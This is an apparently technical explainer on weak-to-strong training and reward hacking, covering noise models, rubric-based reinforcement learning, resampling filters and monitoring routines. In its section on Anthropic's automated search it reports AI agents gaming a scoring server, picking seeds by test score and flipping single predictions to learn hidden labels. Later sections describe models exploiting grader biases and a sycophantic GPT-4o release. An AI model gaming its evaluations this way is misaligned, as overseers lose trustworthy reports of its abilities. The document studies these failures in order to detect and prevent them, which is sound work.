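Suppose the strong model gives an answer a 0.10 chance of being good, and the grader has its usual sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.70. If the grader passes the answer, the chance that it is good rises to 0.095/(0.095 + 0.27), or about 0.26. Ordinary training would treat this answer as good, while training with the noise model would treat it as probably bad, but less certainly than before the pass.

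The features matter because the same verdict can be stronger evidence for some answers than for others. In the running example, the grader passes 97% of good long answers and 50% of bad ones, but 94% of good short answers and 12.5% of bad ones. If the prior probability that an answer is good is 0.10, a pass raises it to 0.18 for a long answer and to 0.45 for a short one.

Step 3 needs no strong labels, though this makes it depend heavily on the prior. Suppose the grader passes 36.5% of the answers with a prior of 0.10 and 88.5% of those with a prior of 0.90. If its error rates are the same in both groups, then

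$$0.10\,p+0.90\,(1-q)=0.365,\qquad 0.90\,p+0.10\,(1-q)=0.885.$$

The solution is $p$ = 0.95 and $q$ = 0.70. Real versions use the same logic but fit many cases and features at once.

If the strong model is overconfident and the two groups are really 30% and 70% good, the same grader would pass 49.5% of the first and 75.5% of the second. Solving with the strong model's wrong priors would then give a sensitivity of 0.79 and a specificity of 0.54. The grader would look much worse than it is, and the posteriors would end up even closer to those priors. The company can avoid this by estimating the error rates from its audit sample.

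The calculation also assumes that the two models' mistakes are independent given the features and the true label. If the strong model assigns a bad answer a 0.90 probability of being good and the grader passes it, the posterior rises to 0.97. A shared mistake therefore gets a more confident label than either model would justify alone, and the CAPA results suggest that capable models share many mistakes. In the version that Wen and colleagues describe, one feature is whether the strong model agrees with the weak label. The statistical model's inputs therefore include part of what it is meant to explain, which makes its fitted rates hard to interpret as real error rates.

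### Anthropic's automated search

AI agents, not Wen and colleagues, designed this noise model. In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better weak-to-strong methods. Each agent started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion. The agents wrote code, trained models and shared their findings on a forum, and a remote server scored the predictions they submitted.

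The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents worked mainly on chat preferences, where a model chooses the better of two responses. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test data also included pairs from the benchmarks RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The researchers held back two further tasks, checking maths solutions and checking code, to test whether the methods would transfer.

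Two of the researchers had first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on confident weak labels, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their combined work took about 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The table describes five of the agents' methods, but not the one that scored 0.97.

| Method | What it relies on | PGR on chat |
|---|---|---|
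| CCS with evolution strategy | A pattern in the student's activations, and answers that stay the same when the order changes | 0.93 |
| Noise model | The strong model's prior and the teacher's estimated error rates | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Weak labels that fit the student's representation of the data | 0.75 |
| Two-phase training | The teacher's most confident half of the labels, then all of them | 0.68 |
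| Epiplexity | Labels on which the student's loss falls most during training | 0.62 |

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction in a model's activations that separates a statement from its contradiction, without using labels. The agents' method uses the weak labels to determine which end of that direction means "better" and to help choose the training examples.

Overlap density resembles the filters that failed for EleutherAI. The agents' version keeps half of the data instead of 90%, and favours examples where the teacher is moderately unsure. These changes may explain the better result, but the task was also different, and the agents had far more feedback on what worked.

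The main reason to treat the scores with caution is that the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and learned their PGR on the test data each time. If each submission's score had a standard error of 0.05, the highest-scoring of 100 equally good submissions would look about 0.13 better than it was. An error of that size couldn't raise a score from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily change the order of the methods in the table.

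The agents also exploited the server directly. Some tried many random seeds, kept the model with the best test score and used it to train the next one. Others changed the prediction for a single test example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the true label. Wen and colleagues say that limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was very strict, around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

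Other shortcuts did not use the teacher at all. On maths, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs against tests they had written, or worked out which model had written each program and how often that model was right. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's shorter account of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so others could have gone unnoticed.

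The transfer tests are better evidence because the agents had developed the methods on other data. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the strong model gave before training, which were much less accurate for code. The researchers allowed some retuning of the methods' settings for the new tasks, so even these figures may be slightly too high.

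The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, with Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of chat preferences. The best configuration improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's shorter account says that this test used the agents' most effective method, while its longer report, by Wen and colleagues, says that it used the noise model, which scored 0.78 on the small models. The longer report is more specific and explains why the method failed, so it is probably right. If so, the study did not test the 0.97 method at this scale.

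According to Wen and colleagues, Sonnet 4's base model showed too little preference between responses to correct the weak labels. Under the noise model, with a prior of 0.50, a pass from the running example's grader gives a posterior of 0.76 and a fail gives 0.07. The label therefore always agrees with the weak verdict, and the student still learns the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's preferences poorly, because they only had it choose between A and B without reasoning first.

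### A confident student beside an unsure teacher

A student can also be wrong where the teacher gave it little guidance. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure this with pairs of responses that people have compared. A model's confidence in a response runs from 0 to 1, and 0.5 means the model assigns both responses equal likelihood. Their measure is the share of the student's errors in which the student's confidence in the better response is below 0.25 while the teacher's is between 0.25 and 0.75. They call this "blind-spot deception", but say it isn't proof of intent to deceive.

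The teacher, Llama-3.2-3B, learned from human preferences, and the student, Llama-3.1-8B, learned from the teacher's preferences. Each learned either by imitating preferred responses or by reinforcement learning, which gives four combinations. The researchers ran all four on two datasets about harmful content, each with 5,000 test pairs. The table gives the measure for each combination, with the variance of the student's confidence in brackets.

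| Teacher's training | Student's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% (0.014) | 2.3% (0.025) |
| Imitation | Reinforcement | 1.9% (0.016) | 16.2% (0.041) |
| Reinforcement | Imitation | 0.6% (0.014) | 4.0% (0.025) |
| Reinforcement | Reinforcement | 45.7% (0.088) | 7.3% (0.050) |

The variance of the student's confidence had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the measure, and 0.89 without the extreme case in the bottom row. How closely the two models' confidence moved together had a lower correlation with the measure, at 0.60. Osooli and colleagues suggest variance as a possible early warning, but it isn't enough by itself. On HH-RLHF, the student with the highest variance scored 7.3% on the measure, while another with lower variance and an imitation-trained teacher scored 16.2%. The researchers think the teacher's training changes where it is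 unsure.

Part of the correlation follows from the definitions. A student can be confidently wrong only if its confidence is far from 0.5, and a high variance means more of its scores are far from 0.5. The correlation was also measured in only eight settings, all with Llama models. A version of the abstract on Microsoft's website calls variance the strongest "predictor" of these errors, but nobody has used it to predict them in a new setting.

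A bigger problem is that the students were wrong on 47% to 56% of the test pairs, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Confidence is based on how likely the model is to write each response, and a model may write acceptable answers without giving them a higher probability than the alternatives. The students' errors may therefore be a poor guide to those of a student that grades well. The paper's figures also conflict. For the student in the 45.7% case, the supplement reports a mean confidence of 0.502 and a standard deviation of 0.117 on the test pairs. With that spread, at most 13% of the scores could fall below 0.2, yet the paper reports 847 errors in that range, which is 17% of all pairs.

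Osooli and colleagues also derive a limit on the student's error that needs none of the conditions behind the disagreement theorem:

$$\text{student error}\le\left(\sqrt{\text{teacher error}}+\sqrt{\text{disagreement}}\right)^2.$$

Under the disagreement theorem, the student's error is at most 0.15 when the teacher's error is 0.20 and the disagreement is 0.05. If the theorem's conditions don't hold, the limit is 0.45.

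### Checking the student with few strong labels

Strong labels are most informative where the teacher and student disagree. If there are two possible verdicts, exactly one of the models is right in each such case, so these cases determine which model is more accurate. In the earlier example, the two disagreed on 24 of 100 questions, and the student was right on 18 of them. On 10,000 similar cases, the company could pick 200 of the 2,400 disagreements at random for its specialists to mark. If the student is right on 150 of those, it is 0.24 × (0.75 − 0.25), or 12 points, more accurate than the teacher, with a 95% margin of about three points. The margin would be more than twice as wide if the 200 cases were picked at random from the whole set.

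Inherited errors are among the other cases, where the models agree but may both be wrong. Estimating how common they are requires a second sample. If the specialists mark 200 of the 7,600 agreements and find that both models are wrong on 58, then inherited errors make up about 22% of all cases, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. The company can use this figure to compare training methods. A method that lowers the student's error rate but leaves this figure unchanged has mostly removed the student's own mistakes.

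Some checks need no new labels. If controlled edits have shown that the teacher prefers longer answers, the company can show the same pairs to the student to see whether it shares that preference. If the student will work as a grader, the company can have it mark the 500 audited answers and compute both its judge bias and its accuracy, as long as those answers were not part of its training.

When specialists have time to review only a few dozen cases, those where the student is confident and the teacher is unsure are a sensible place to look for problems. These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate.

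### When the student's own judgment is wrong

The confidence loss, the noise model and CCS all assume that the strong model has a roughly correct idea of what a good answer is. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when that assumption is false. The paper studies methods that draw answers out of a pretrained model with no labels, or with labels only for a much easier task. These experiments have no weak teacher, so they isolate the risk of relying on the strong model.

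In one test, Llama 3.1 8B had to tell correct solutions to school maths problems from incorrect ones. The researchers altered one randomly chosen solution in each pair, for example by adding exclamation marks or a note that a character agreed with it. The methods did worse as the added feature became more prominent, because they partly picked out that feature instead of the correct solution. In another test, each political statement was labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods found the political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

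Another test varied the mix of training examples. In a search for malicious computer commands, for instance, 99% or all of the training examples were safe. The last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, to see whether the methods would give the opinions middling scores. No method did reliably well on any of the three problems. Combining several predictors, or adding labels from an easier task, helped only partly.

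A weak teacher might prevent some of these failures, since its labels at least point towards the right task. But if the teacher and student both rely on the same irrelevant feature, the labels will reinforce it. Canavan and colleagues also warn that the usual test datasets avoid these difficulties, because they are balanced and every question has an answer. Burns and colleagues deliberately balanced the language tasks on which the confidence loss did so well, so the warning applies to those results too.

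*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) tries to limit the risk by using the strong model's own labels only on questions it can probably answer, and weak labels on the rest. The company can test where its student's labels are more accurate than the weak grader's. Before any training, it has the student mark the 500 audited answers and looks at those where the student and the weak grader disagree. Suppose there are 100, and the student is right on 55. Overall, that gives little reason to prefer either model. But if the student is right on 35 of the 40 long answers and only 20 of the 60 short ones, the company should use the student's labels on long answers and the weak labels on short ones.

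## Using the weak grader as a reward or filter

A weak grader used as a filter or reward scores new outputs as the model writes them, whereas a fixed set of weak labels contains all of the grader's mistakes before training starts. Filtering keeps the high-scoring outputs and a reward reinforces them, including any that the grader has overrated. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes how strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score.

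Suppose 1% of a model's outputs contain a phrase that makes the grader pass anything, and the grader passes half of the other outputs. A developer trains the model to reproduce the outputs that passed, then repeats the process. Outputs with the phrase pass twice as often as the rest, so each round doubles their odds. After ten rounds, the odds have risen from 1:99 to about 10:1, and 91% of outputs contain the phrase. An audit of 300 outputs before training would have included about three with the phrase. Best-of-$n$ can multiply an error's share by at most $n$, but repeated training has no such limit, so the early audit is very weak evidence about the final model.

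### Filtering by resampling

The simplest filter samples answers to a question until the grader passes one. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the accepted answer is right. Suppose 20% of sampled answers are right, and the grader passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 19% of all sampled answers are right and pass, while 24% are wrong and pass, so an accepted answer is right 19 times in 43, or about 44% of the time.

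The accepted answer is right only 44% of the time, regardless of the number of attempts. More attempts only raise the chance that something passes, which is 94% with five attempts and practically certain with fifty. Resampling therefore would not bring this model level with one that gets half of its first attempts right.

A better grader raises the limit on how accurate accepted answers can be. If it passes only 5% of wrong answers, an accepted answer is right about 83% of the time, and finding one takes 4.3 attempts on average instead of 2.3. When attempts are easy to generate, it is worth giving up some sensitivity to gain specificity. If a strict grader failed half of the right answers but passed only 1% of the wrong ones, an accepted answer would be right 93% of the time, and finding one would take about nine attempts on average.

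Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original unit tests served as the weak grader, and extended versions with many more tests served as the reference evaluator. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task.

Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so more attempts could not have brought them up to GPT-4o's accuracy. The wrong programs that passed were also worse in other ways, such as how well they followed the naming conventions in the prompt. Much of the effect came from a subset of tasks with poor tests, and the experiments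 covered only code.

### Why more attempts can do harm

Real questions differ in difficulty, which makes resampling worse than the fixed ceiling suggests. Suppose half the questions are easy, with 80% of attempts right, and half are hard, with 5% right. The grader again passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| Attempts allowed | Questions with a right answer accepted | Questions with a wrong answer accepted | Wrong share of accepted answers |
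|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 17.3% | 30% |
| 2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 36% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 40.8% | 44% |
| No limit | 53.5% | 46.5% | 47% |

Most of the easy questions get a passing answer on the first attempt, so later attempts go to the hard ones, where most passing answers are wrong. If a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, the company does best to stop after one attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in their programs. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong program that passed a penalty between 0 and 8. At a penalty of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that test, even though they treated computing as free. At a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and much more slowly for the Code Llama models, and they couldn't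 explain the difference.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that wrong outputs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often. This is consistent with the result for weaker models, because one finding concerns the share of wrong answers that pass and the other concerns the share of accepted answers that are right. If a stronger model gets 60% of attempts right and 40% of its wrong answers pass, 78% of its accepted answers are right, compared with 44% for the weaker model. A company that reused the old false-pass rate of 30% would have expected 83%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* therefore recommends measuring the grader's error rates again whenever the generator changes. It also warns that adding judges can make the acceptance of wrong answers more likely if they share blind spots, as in the earlier example of majority voting.

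Developers often use the same kind of filter to build training sets, keeping only the solutions that pass. The wrong solutions that get through then become examples for the next model to imitate.

### How reward and quality come apart

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of optimisation against a learned reward. Human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of those comparisons to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave its responses.

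They measured the strength of optimisation by the KL divergence between the starting model's outputs and the optimised model's. For best-of-$n$ it is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, which is 1.8 for the best of 16 and only 10 for the best of 60,000. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where RL is reinforcement learning. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimisation eats into it. The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, levelled off and in many runs fell.

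For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, with a value of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak comes at an $n$ of about 12, and the gain is 0.63 standard deviations of the gold score. A better proxy, with $\beta = 0.3$, would move the peak to an $n$ of about 43 and raise the gain to 0.83. The best-of-$n$ formula was chosen using data up to $n$ = 1,000 and then checked up to 60,000, so its fit beyond 1,000 was a prediction.

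Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and allowed more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, proxy size changed $\beta$ but hardly affected $\alpha$. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were little better than guessing. Training on four times as much new data gave substantially better results, while repeating the same data four times made no difference. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

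Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar gain, so a team can't use the same KL limit for both. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

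### Random and systematic error in the reward

The damage depends on what kind of mistakes the grader makes. If its mistakes are random from call to call, and its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every kind of answer, the average reward rises with the model's accuracy at a rate equal to Youden's $J$. With a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, $J$ is 0.65, so an improvement of ten percentage points in accuracy raises the average reward by 6.5 points. The signal is weaker than it would be with a perfect grader, but a more accurate model still earns a higher average reward. Training averages over many thousands of verdicts, so it can tolerate random mistakes that would make a filter unreliable, since a filter acts on one verdict at a time.

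A weak grader's systematic mistakes can make it reward a worse strategy more than a better one. In the running example, the grader passed 75% of bad answers that contained one of its own misconceptions, but only 4% of short bad answers that didn't. Suppose that working through a hard question gives a right answer 20% of the time and otherwise a short wrong answer without the misconception. Since the grader passes 95% of right answers, the average reward for working through the question is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.04, or about 0.22. Repeating the misconception averages 0.75. Training on this reward will teach the model to repeat the misconception, and more training will strengthen the habit.

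Gao and colleagues make a similar distinction for numerical scores. If the proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then on average an output's quality exceeds the mean by a fraction

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)}+\text{Var(noise)}}$$

of its excess score. With equal variances, an output that scores two points above average is one point better on average. Selection on the noise wastes half of the apparent gain, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. The gold scores in their experiments fell, so independent noise of this sort can't be the whole cause. The noise might occasionally produce very large errors, which selection would seek out, or the proxies might be systematically wrong about some outputs.

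Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, work out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. Let $\sigma$ be the spread of true quality, $K$ the limit on KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of responses that are relevant to any one prompt. The gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

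The second term comes from counting relevant responses. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt, and the expected best of $m$ normally distributed values is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$ above the average. If $p$ is 1%, 10,000 comparisons support a KL of 5.3 and a gain of 3.3$\sigma$, while 100,000 support a KL of 7.6 and a gain of 3.9$\sigma$. So a team that collects more data should relax its limit only slightly.

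Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and also held when they added random noise to the preference labels. But their theory assumes that the labels follow true quality apart from such noise, so it gives no safe limit for a grader with systematic preferences.

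Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training from human feedback, describes a check in which Anthropic split the preference data in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised against the first and scored the results with both. A gap between the two scores reveals errors caused by too little data, but the check won't reveal a preference for flattery if both halves contain that preference.

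Researchers can also deliberately give a grader systematic errors, as Burns and colleagues did with the labels of their weak teachers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a model judge and train another model against it. Because they know the bias, they can see when the model starts to exploit it, which is hard when several natural biases act at once. They compare biases by how easily the model discovers them and how much it can gain from them, and they test an AI agent that looks in training logs for the point where exploitation starts.

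### Training against a checklist

The fullest recent study of a natural weak grader in this role is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), from the data company Scale AI. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer open-ended medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms". A verifier model decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

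One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and another used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. For evaluation only, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the verifier that all three panel members rejected, which they call the exploitation rate.

| | GPT-4o-mini, medical | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medical | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
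|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly passed | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Criteria wrongly failed | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Judge bias, in points | +3.5 | +15.4 | +1.6 | +3.1 |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% | 15% to 21% | 19% to 28% |

On the medical questions, roughly a third of GPT-4o-mini's passes were already wrong before training began, despite a seemingly tolerable agreement rate of 83%. This was because the untrained model met only about a quarter of the criteria. By the end of training, about two-thirds of the new credits were wrong. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the exploitation rate showed no upward trend. Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate for larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

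The training reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini started at 0.214, peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the GPT-4o-mini model lost 25% of its earlier gain after the peak, though their scores imply about 19%. Training with GPT-4o-mini was still better than no training, but the final gain was more than a third smaller than with GPT-OSS-120B.

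GPT-5.4 described why the verifier had failed in each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common:

- A criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them (36%).
- The answer never stated the required point, or left out its reason or qualification, and the verifier filled in the rest (35%).
- The answer covered a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific claim (29%).

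The mix of errors hardly changed during training, or between subjects or verifiers, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. This points to systematic error that a team could address in advance, for instance by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

The panel itself can be wrong. Compared against about 3,200 human expert verdicts in each subject, GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as the individual panel members, and GPT-4o-mini was only four to six points behind them on a measure that balances passes and fails. Some of the credit that GPT-OSS-120B gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been correct. A modest difference in accuracy on ordinary answers can also apparently become a large one under optimisation. Each configuration had only one training run, so the exact figures could vary.

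### A warning sign without a stronger judge

The panel needs three expensive calls for each answer at every check. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which uses only the trained model's own probabilities:

1. Put the rubric in the model's prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the model gives those answers with the rubric in the prompt.
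3. Compute it again for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all answers.

If the averages are −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap near zero means that the model writes much the same way without the rubric as with it. The calculation doesn't use the verifier's verdicts, so the verifier's mistakes can't directly inflate the gap.

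Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The gap and the panel's score peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the weak verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of the run. The signal depends on the model following a rubric well when it can see one. The untrained model did so here, scoring 0.75 on medical questions with the rubric in its prompt, about twice the score reached without the rubric at any stage of weak-verifier training.

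### What the rubric leaves out

Even a perfect verifier would reward only what the rubric mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judge models compare answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with those from the untrained model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

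On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's rating rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted material, so adding more was nearly always the safest way to score.

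The judges' instructions probably widened the gap. Conciseness was one of five scoring dimensions, and a long list with several mistakes was supposed to score below a shorter, accurate answer. On HealthBench, whose rubrics give more weight to avoiding faults, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Still, all three judges rated factual correctness lower, which is worse by any reasonable standard. The weak verifier again did more damage, lowering the overall rating on medical questions by 2.26 points in one comparison, while the strong verifier lowered it by 0.95.

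### Limiting drift and repairing the rubric

The usual defence is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the starting model, which Lambert describes as the main control used in practice. The evidence for it is mixed. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping, in that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Mahmoud and colleagues used a small KL penalty in all their runs, and the model still exploited the weak verifier. Limiting the divergence can limit the damage, but a team needs labels from the stronger evaluator to choose the limit.

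A stronger verifier helped much more in the Scale experiments, and it needn't be the most expensive model available. Other proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so that the list the model optimises against keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. *RubricArmor* seems better suited to omissions, since dropping criteria can't add a missing one.

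### Teaching the grader during training

Another option is to update the grader as the model changes. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. A copy of each model served as its weak grader. Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 stood in for human experts and gave detailed comments as well as scores.

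Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, but took on the order of 100,000 expert reviews. The table gives the share of that gain each method achieved, which is a form of PGR measured from the untrained model's score.

| Grader | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Experiment plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, training stopped at the peak | 8% | 39% |
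| Updated through a new rubric in its prompt | 35%, with 50 times fewer expert reviews | 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on the expert's comments | 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

New rubrics in the prompt restored the grader's agreement with the expert at most once. They stopped working after the first round of training against the grader, and for Haiku they never beat the original prompt. Fine-tuning on fresh reviews worked much better, but only when the reviews included the expert's comments. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores, from as many reviews as the largest fine-tuning run used, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps of every update. Comments alone worked as well as comments with scores.

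Ye and Benton found that choosing the cases where the grader was most uncertain, or furthest from the expert, was no better than choosing at random. The expert's score sometimes fell even when the grader's scores correlated positively with the expert's. They ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks, and human experts would be less consistent than a single model. Wang and colleagues warn in their survey that graders and models trained in alternation may develop shared blind spots. Fresh reviews from outside the training loop reduce this risk only where the expert can see the fault.

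### A monitoring routine

Ye and Benton found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened, so a team needs to catch it early. In their experiments with prompts, they collected 100 new expert reviews every 50 training steps and updated the grader if the expert's score had fallen by more than one standard deviation since the last check. *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger judge from another model family regrade outputs every 20 steps, and tracks both its score and the share of criteria that only the training judge credits. A company could combine these as follows:

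1. Set aside questions that training will not use, and audit the untrained model's answers to them.
2. Every 50 steps, save the model and have it answer 100 of these questions. The weak grader and the reference evaluator mark the answers independently.
3. Record both average scores, the judge bias and the share of the grader's passes that were wrong.
4. Have the evaluator give an overall verdict before looking at any rubric.
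5. If the strong score falls, pause training and mark more answers from the current model and from the best saved one.
6. If the fall is real, go back to the best saved model. Update the grader with the new labels, test it on fresh answers, and only then resume.

Developers should use the strong evaluator's score to decide when to stop training, because the weak grader's score may keep rising until the end whether or not the model is improving. The weak grader's bias often grows while the model is still improving, so growing bias is a reason to check the strong score more often.

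A hundred pass-or-fail labels give only a rough estimate of a model's score. At a true score of 0.70, the standard error is 4.6 points, or 6.5 points for the difference between two separate samples. Even if the true score hasn't changed, the measured score will fall by more than one standard error of the difference about one time in six, so a company that checks twenty times should expect false alarms. Marking 200 more answers from each model reduces the standard error of the difference to 3.7 points, and using the same questions for both models usually reduces it further.

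Twenty checks would also take 2,000 strong labels, four times what the company's specialists can provide. A stronger model could do the frequent checks, and the specialists could mark 100 answers at each of three or four points to make sure the stronger model hasn't been fooled too.

The overall verdict in step 4 guards against faults that nobody thought to measure. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it agree with almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts that a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the other reward signals. Offline tests looked good, and users in trials preferred the new version. Expert testers had reported that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released it anyway.

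As with early stopping, the company should reserve at least 100 strong labels to measure the final model on questions that weren't used in any of the checks.
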